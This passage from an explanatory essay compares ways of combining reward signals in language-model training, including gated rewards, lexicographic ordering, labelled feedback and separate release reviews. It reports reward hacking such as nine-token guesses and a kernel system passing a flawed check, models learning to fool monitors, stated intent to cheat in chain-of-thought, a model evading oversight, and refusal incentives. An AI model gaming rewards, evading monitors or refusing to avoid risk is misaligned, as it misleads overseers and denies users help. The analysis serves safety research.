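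The gate helped less with ordinary GRPO. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, but accuracy fell by about one point on each of three other problem sets. The gate also made priorities easier to adjust. With both training methods, lowering the weight on the length score produced a steady rise in overlong responses only when the score was gated.

Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG, applies the same idea to any number of channels. Li and colleagues call the chosen channel the anchor. With correctness RP as the anchor and one auxiliary channel RA, the reward is

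R = RP × (1 + λ RA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. They used λ = 1, so a wrong answer of any length scores 0, a right but long one 0.5, and a right and short one 1. This is half of what a developer gets by adding correctness to Liu and colleagues' gated length score with equal weights. GRPO ignores that factor of two, so under GRPO the two gates are the same. TAG's own contributions are a proof and a method of choosing the anchor.

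In the two-channel example, a guess is right 10 percent of the time, so it now earns 0.1 on average. The worked solution earns 0.1 for being right and short plus 0.81 × 0.5 for being right but long, or 0.505 in total. By Theorem 2, average GRPO updates then move all the probability to the worked solution, whatever the starting point. This holds for any positive λ, as long as worked solutions sometimes succeed and guesses are sometimes wrong.

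The proof reverses the argument behind the collapse. A short wrong answer scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. If a group contains no right answer, all the totals are zero, so the update is zero and the normalisation has no small auxiliary reward to magnify. When a guess and a worked solution have the same luck, their rewards differ only if the guess fails, in which case the worked solution may still earn 0.5. Like Theorem 1, the result covers the eventual outcome but not the time needed to reach it. In one unfavourable case, the worked solution took 1.2 million updates to win.

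In the real runs, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 175 tokens with TAG and 310 with correctness-only training, a 44 percent reduction. Its pass@4 with TAG was 0.581, about five points lower than with correctness-only training. The smaller model's responses were 33 percent shorter with TAG, and its pass@4 was about three points lower. With the negative-answer check, where almost no right answer can earn the bonus, TAG matched correctness-only training at both sizes.

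The programming results were similar, but the speed gains were smaller. The 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 was 0.595, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone, and average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds. Li and colleagues also trained models on correctness, brevity and negative answers at once. TAG kept 82 percent of the smaller model's correctness-only accuracy and 90 percent of the larger one's, while the equal sum kept about 5 percent.

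The lower-score rule also gives no reward to short wrong answers, but it failed because it gives none to long right answers either. In the two-channel example, the guess and the worked solution would earn the same average reward of 0.1. In the real experiment, only 0.3 percent of the larger model's untrained responses were both right and under 200 tokens, so a bare guess was more likely to earn the reward than a worked solution. TAG avoids this by giving half the reward for a long right answer.

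But TAG can strongly favor brevity on problems that the model already solves. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are right, four short and four long. The short ones get an advantage of +0.94 and the long ones −0.94, the same as if the long answers had been wrong. The size of λ makes no difference here because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, just as it cancelled the small brevity weight. The model might then learn to give short answers to harder problems that need longer reasoning. A search agent with a similar bonus for using few searches could learn to stop searching too early. The loss of three to five points in pass@4 under the brevity check is consistent with such an effect, although Li and colleagues did not test for it.

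### A gate that opens gradually

Verma gated the search agent's reward on its F1 score, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so the gate opens by degrees:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × auxiliary

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and "auxiliary" combines the other four parts of the agent's earlier reward (the grounding score and the three penalties). The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma preferred this to an all-or-nothing gate because an almost-right answer still gets some credit for good behaviour.

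Because the opening is gradual, a higher auxiliary part can still make up for a lower F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.7 and nothing from the auxiliary part scores 0.7. If the auxiliary part could reach 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 could score 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81. Smaller auxiliary weights would limit this, but an answer could still outscore one with a slightly higher F1.

The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that fails after twenty redundant searches scores 0, the same as one that fails after a single search. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to search efficiently, or even to write valid commands, on questions it cannot yet answer.

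According to Verma, the gate ended the reward hacking seen with the plain sum. Between steps 500 and 750 of the gated run, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of single-search questions and 5.6 points on another, while grounding stayed at 100 percent. The run also used Clip-Cov, a technique that limits updates on the tokens most responsible for making the agent's outputs uniform, so the improvement can't be credited to the gate alone. These results also stop at step 750, before step 1,000, where the ungated agent's accuracy was clearly lower.

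### Choosing the channel to trust

A gate needs an anchor, and Li and colleagues propose choosing it by a test that does not require anyone to say which channel is primary. They train a separate copy of the model on each channel alone for 300 steps. Each copy then writes responses to 256 new problems, and they calculate how much more probable each token is under the copy than under the original model:

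drift = average of [log p_copy(token) − log p_original(token)]

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The channel with the least drift becomes the anchor, on the reasoning that a model exploiting a faulty or easy signal tends to adopt behaviour that was very improbable under the original model, such as nine-token answers.

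The test chose correctness in all eight comparisons across the two Qwen3 models. The auxiliary copies drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness copies. Measuring drift on text written by the original model works badly because that text contains almost no examples of the new behaviour. For the larger model, measuring it this way would have led the test to pick brevity over correctness.

The narrowest margin was for the larger model on the negative-answer task, where the auxiliary copy drifted by 1.46 and the correctness copy by 0.52. But the correctness copy of the same model drifted by 1.01 in the brevity comparison. If drift can vary that much under the same reward, a factor of 2.8 is not a wide margin.

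Low drift can also mean that there was nothing to learn. For example, a developer might add a politeness check that the model already passes every time. All the responses in every group then tie, so the copy trained on politeness does not drift, and the test selects politeness as the anchor. Because politeness is always satisfied, the gate stays open and TAG adds correctness and brevity, with equal weights if both have the same λ, which is the sum that caused the collapse. A developer who knows that correctness matters most would do better to choose it as the anchor directly. Li and colleagues also note that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

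### What a gate assumes

Gating keeps the other channels from outweighing the anchor, but it doesn't stop a model from faking the anchor itself. Sakana's kernel-writing system, which got past a flawed correctness check, would also have passed a gate based on that check. A gate might even have increased the incentive to exploit the flaw, since fooling that one check would have made every other reward available. The fixes for a weak anchor are those the measurement view recommends, such as better tests and graders that are harder to fool.

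The other assumption is that one channel deserves priority over the rest. TAG does not cover cases with several primary channels or none, which Li and colleagues leave for future work. A gate suits mathematics because a model cannot get the right answer by doing nothing, whereas a chatbot can usually be safe by refusing to help.

Suppose a developer makes safety the anchor and helpfulness the auxiliary channel. A refusal then earns 1/(1 + λ), a safe and helpful answer earns 1, and an unsafe answer earns 0. If an attempt to help is safe and useful with probability p and otherwise unsafe, attempting has a higher expected reward than refusing when p > 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the chatbot maximizes its expected reward by refusing any request where more than half its attempts would be unsafe, but with λ = 9, it does so by attempting requests even where almost 90% of its attempts would be unsafe.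 The developer therefore still has to decide, by choosing λ, how much risk of an unsafe answer to accept for the chance of a helpful one.

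## Keeping signals separate and reviewing each one

A gate changes how channels combine, but it still gives the optimiser a single number. Developers can avoid this by using typed signals, which are feedback labelled by the kind of error it reports and never merged into a common score. Typed signals can be used in training a model, rewriting an agent's instructions automatically, monitoring a model's behaviour, and deciding whether to release it. There is little direct evidence that they reduce reward hacking, because most of the experiments measured task performance instead.

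### Choosing from a set of policies

With a vector reward, a policy's value is a list of averages, one for each channel. A policy that answers 70 percent of problems correctly and stays within the length limit 60 percent of the time has the value (70, 60). One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every channel and better on at least one. Here are five invented policies for the mathematics model.

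| Policy | Right | Within the limit | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 10% | none |
| Q | 70% | 60% | none |
| R | 65% | 55% | Q |
| S | 60% | 62% | none |
| T | 50% | 90% | none |

A person can discard R without deciding how much each channel matters, because Q is better on both. Among the other four, any that does better on one channel does worse on the other, so a person has to choose between them. Few people would want S, which has ten fewer right answers in a hundred than Q and only two more short responses, but discarding it still requires a judgement about how much correctness and brevity matter.

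Defenders of a single reward point out that the person's choice still reveals a trade-off between the signals. But the person chooses after seeing what is achievable, while a developer who sets weights before training has to guess.

Discarding dominated policies, meaning those that another policy beats on every channel, works best with few channels. If 100 policies had unrelated scores on two channels, only about five would remain on average. With ten channels, at least 90 would remain on average, because one policy beats another on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. The developer would then have paid to train all 100 and hardly narrowed the choice.

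### Strict priority between rewards

A developer who knows which channel matters most can use lexicographic ordering, which finds the policies that maximise the reward from that channel, then chooses among them by the second reward, and so on down the list. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed training algorithms that follow this rule.

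Exact ties are rare, so the algorithms count options as tied if they fall within a set tolerance of the best. In one version, the agent separately estimates how much of each reward an action will bring. It discards every action whose estimate for the first reward is below the best by more than the tolerance, then repeats the test on the second reward with the actions that remain. Suppose a driving agent puts safety first and has a tolerance of 0.05.

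| Action | Expected safety reward | Expected progress reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | −0.02 | 4 | 3.98 |
| Keep speed | −0.30 | 9 | 8.70 |

Keeping speed has the highest sum, but it falls 0.30 short on safety, so the agent discards it regardless of its progress score. The agent treats slowing down and braking as tied on safety, and chooses slowing down because it scores higher on progress. With a tolerance below 0.02, the agent would brake.

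The tolerance is therefore a trade-off with a limit. A tiny gain in progress can use up the whole 0.05 of safety, but no gain, however large, can buy more than that in a single decision. Small losses can still add up over a long task. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's eventual shortfall on the first reward is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

where τ is the tolerance and γ is the factor by which rewards count for less with each step into the future. With a tolerance of 0.05 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 5, a hundred times the tolerance for one decision. To guarantee the exact lexicographic result, the tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, and designers generally can't know that difference in advance.

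A tolerance can also let quality decline over several models if developers compare each new model only with the one before it. Suppose correctness comes first, with a tolerance of ten points, and three successive models score (80, 10), (72, 20) and (64, 30) on correctness and brevity. Each new model beats its predecessor, because a loss of eight points in correctness counts as a tie and brevity has improved. But the first model beats the third, which scores 16 points lower on correctness. Measuring the tolerance from the highest correctness score so far would prevent this decline.

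Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms in three small simulations, in which the agents had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise a reward second. In a pole-balancing task, the lexicographic agents all learned fairly safe behaviour, and one of them earned about as much reward as standard algorithms did. In the next task, agents had to cross a large grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moved them on about one step in ten. The safest lexicographic agent earned no reward. That fits strict priority, since an agent that never goes near the unsafe squares can't be pushed into one. Two other lexicographic agents were less safe but earned more reward than any of the rival safety methods.

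The third task was to drive through a busy intersection. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions much better than a random agent, but the lexicographic agents still increased their reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It would be a bad way for a real car to fail, because a car that can't avoid collisions should not be learning to arrive more often. Putting safety first does not set a minimum level of safety, so a designer who needs one has to add it separately.

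The lexicographic method closest to language-model training also uses a weighted sum. It maximises the second objective while keeping the first from falling below the level it has reached, and it does this by summing the objectives with coefficients that change during training. The rule for changing the coefficients gives the first objective strict priority. Li and colleagues' constrained training worked in a similar way, although it set its minimum for brevity instead of correctness, and the model still ended up giving nine-token guesses. No controlled comparison of lexicographic training with a weighted sum in a language model appears to exist.

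### Feedback that software can read

GRPO needs a number because it uses arithmetic to adjust a model's parameters. Developers can also improve an agent without changing its parameters, by having a language model rewrite the agent's harness (the prompts, tools and code around its model). The rewriting model reads text, so the feedback it receives can keep every label.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewrites prompts in this way. The method runs the agent on a few examples. For each one, it collects a score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements the answer failed to meet. A language model then uses this record to identify what went wrong and revise one of the prompts.

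*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that sorts feedback by cause. The system first shows the agent the right answer to a training question and has it work out a genuine route to it. It then compares each failed attempt with the successful one, finds the first step where they differ, and records how severe the error was, what caused it and how to fix it. The system groups errors with the same cause, and a rare error keeps its own group so that common ones do not hide it.

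In *SelfMem*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the strongest position on keeping signals separate. Their agent keeps notes on a long conversation and receives warnings about outdated or unsupported facts, along with figures for token use, delay and cost. These signals are "deliberately not collapsed into a single scalar reward". Keeping more notes can improve recall but costs more, while compressing them can lose exact details, and the agent weighs such trade-offs in words. Its judgement is harder to inspect than a formula with published weights.

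All three systems did well on their tasks. SelfMem scored 0.504 on questions about conversations of 100,000 tokens and 0.454 at a million tokens, compared with 0.339 and 0.320 for the strongest competing method, which searched the conversation for relevant passages. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA averaged 54.85 across six tasks, against 48.91 for GRPO, and used about a sixth as many attempts. GRPO was better on the AIME problems, with 38 percent to GEPA's 32. HarnessEvolve raised accuracy on a set of Huawei's own questions about telephone networks from 43.4 to 86.9 percent.

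These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from keeping signals separate, because the systems also differed from the baselines in other ways. Ablations are more informative, and two of the three papers include some.

| System | Version tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, average of four tasks | Develops prompts that are best on at least one example | 61.28 |
| GEPA | Always develops the prompt with the best average | 54.89 |
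| GEPA | Develops a few prompts with the best averages | 53.95 |
| HarnessEvolve, Huawei questions | Full system | 86.9 |
| HarnessEvolve | No check for copied answers and overlong prompts | 80.1 |
| HarnessEvolve | No grouping of errors by cause | 68.6 |
| HarnessEvolve | No successful attempts to compare with failures | 57.8 |

GEPA's ablation supports keeping results separate, but GEPA separates them by example rather than by error signal. If one prompt solves three of four problems and another solves only the fourth, GEPA keeps both, so useful ideas from the weaker prompt remain available. If each example's score were the sum of correctness and brevity, though, that score would still hide trade-offs between the two.

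The drop from 86.9 to 68.6 percent in HarnessEvolve suggests that grouping errors by cause helps a great deal, at least on this one dataset. But each error kept its label even without the grouping, so the test doesn't compare labelled feedback with a number alone. Yang and colleagues did not test SelfMem with the same tools and a single combined score, so SelfMem's advantage could come from the tools.

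The systems also return to a single measure when deciding which version to keep. GEPA accepts a new prompt if it raises the average score on a small batch, and at the end returns the prompt with the best average on a larger set. HarnessEvolve accepts a change if accuracy does not fall on the current batch of 40 tasks and falls by no more than one task on each of the two batches before it. In a separate experiment with SelfMem, a model rewrote the agent's general strategy for keeping notes. Its instructions were to put the benchmark score first and use cost only to break ties, which is a lexicographic ordering. The rewritten strategy raised the score on new conversations from 0.472 to 0.497.

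Written feedback therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a faulty score. Agrawal and colleagues showed how closely GEPA follows its score by reversing it, so that the method looked for prompts that made a model do worse. It found an instruction, padded with trivia about honey and the Nile, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76 to 10 percent. Detailed feedback might even help an optimiser exploit a weak grader by describing exactly what the grader checks.

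None of the three main experiments measured reward hacking. HarnessEvolve came closest, because a separate agent rejected changes that copied training questions and their answers into the harness or added more than five worked examples. Accuracy on new questions was 6.8 points lower without this check, which suggests that some shortcuts got through, but we can't tell how many from accuracy alone. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would run the same checks for two rewriting systems, give one the labelled results and the other only their sum, and then judge the resulting agents by a measure that neither system had used.

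### Signals used only for checking

Developers can also keep a signal out of training. The developer of the mathematics model might train on correctness, format and length, and separately ask people to rate how clear the explanations are. Because the ratings don't affect the reward, the model has no incentive to fake clarity. If the ratings fall while the reward rises, that is a warning sign of reward hacking. However, training under this approach does nothing directly to make the explanations clearer.

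Training against a monitor can make it less informative, because a model may learn to satisfy the monitor without giving up the unwanted behaviour. This is a particular concern with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where it sometimes says it intends to cheat. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders should not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and blocking further progress if the rate exceeds a set threshold.

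Keeping a signal out of the reward takes careful engineering. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a case in which OpenAI failed to do so. In some of the training for its recent models, OpenAI accidentally showed the graders the chain of thought, and the graders' scores influenced the reward. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

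A monitor may become less useful for other reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited what could be seen of the model's outputs to improve its abilities.

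Separate monitoring requires money and staff time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring system added 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

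Even a signal that never enters the reward comes under optimisation pressure if developers use it repeatedly to choose between models. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a safety review by luck. If a developer submits 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Reviewers can reduce this risk by counting earlier submissions, changing the tests and reserving one test for the final candidate.

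### A release decision with separate conditions

Some release rules already keep risks separate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High in one category needs adequate safeguards against that risk before release, even if its capability in the other categories is low. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

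A company could extend this approach to everyday qualities such as candour by setting a minimum score for each and naming a person to decide whether the model has met it. Here is an invented review of a chatbot, with scores out of 100.

| Channel | Weight in the average | Current model | Candidate | Minimum | Reviewer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.35 | 80 | 88 | 78 | Head of testing | Pass |
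| Helpfulness | 0.25 | 78 | 88 | 75 | Product manager | Pass |
| User approval | 0.20 | 75 | 90 | 70 | Head of user research | Pass |
| Safety | 0.10 | 96 | 95 | 95 | Head of safety | Pass |
| Candour | 0.10 | 85 | 60 | 80 | Head of model behaviour | Stop |
| Weighted average | | 80.6 | 86.3 | | | |

A company that looked only at the weighted average would release the candidate, which beats the current model by 5.7 points. The 25-point loss on candour lowers the average by only 2.5 points, while the gains on correctness, helpfulness and approval raise it by 8.3. If the other scores stayed the same, the candidate would still win with a candour score of 4. The separate review blocks the release because higher scores elsewhere cannot make up for a score below 80.

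The review also combines five scores into one yes-or-no answer, but unlike with the average, a gain on one channel can't offset a failure on another. The company can see which condition failed and who made the decision.

Someone must still choose the minimums, and strict minimums can give odd results. A model that scored 79 for candour and 99 for everything else would fail, while one that only just met all five minimums would pass. A company could allow exceptions, but each exception is the kind of trade-off the review was meant to prevent. Requiring a senior person to sign a written reason for each exception would at least leave a record.

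A review also covers only the signals on its list, and OpenAI's list before the GPT-4o update did not include sycophancy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before restoring it. Reviewers therefore need the power to stop a release for reasons not yet on the list.

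Reviewers can also come under pressure. The head of model behaviour in the example might hesitate to block a launch that four colleagues have approved, especially if the weighted average is at the bottom of the page. It would help if reviewers recorded their decisions before seeing each other's results, and if they reported to someone with no stake in the launch date. Careful review still takes time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

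If many people have a veto, they may block nearly everything. Suppose each check wrongly fails a sound model 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. With ten checks, about 40 percent of sound models fail at least one, and with twenty checks about 64 percent do. Allowing one retest of each failed check would reduce the share of sound models blocked by ten checks to about 2.5 percent. But if an unsafe model had a 10 percent chance of passing a check by luck, the retest would raise that chance to 19 percent. A company might therefore reserve vetoes for the most serious failures and treat the other reviews as advice.

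No controlled study seems to have compared release decisions based on weighted averages with those based on separate scores. A company could run one using the records of its past candidate models, including some that later proved faulty. One group of reviewers would see only the weighted averages, and another would see the separate scores. The company could then count how many faulty models each group stopped and how many sound ones it blocked.
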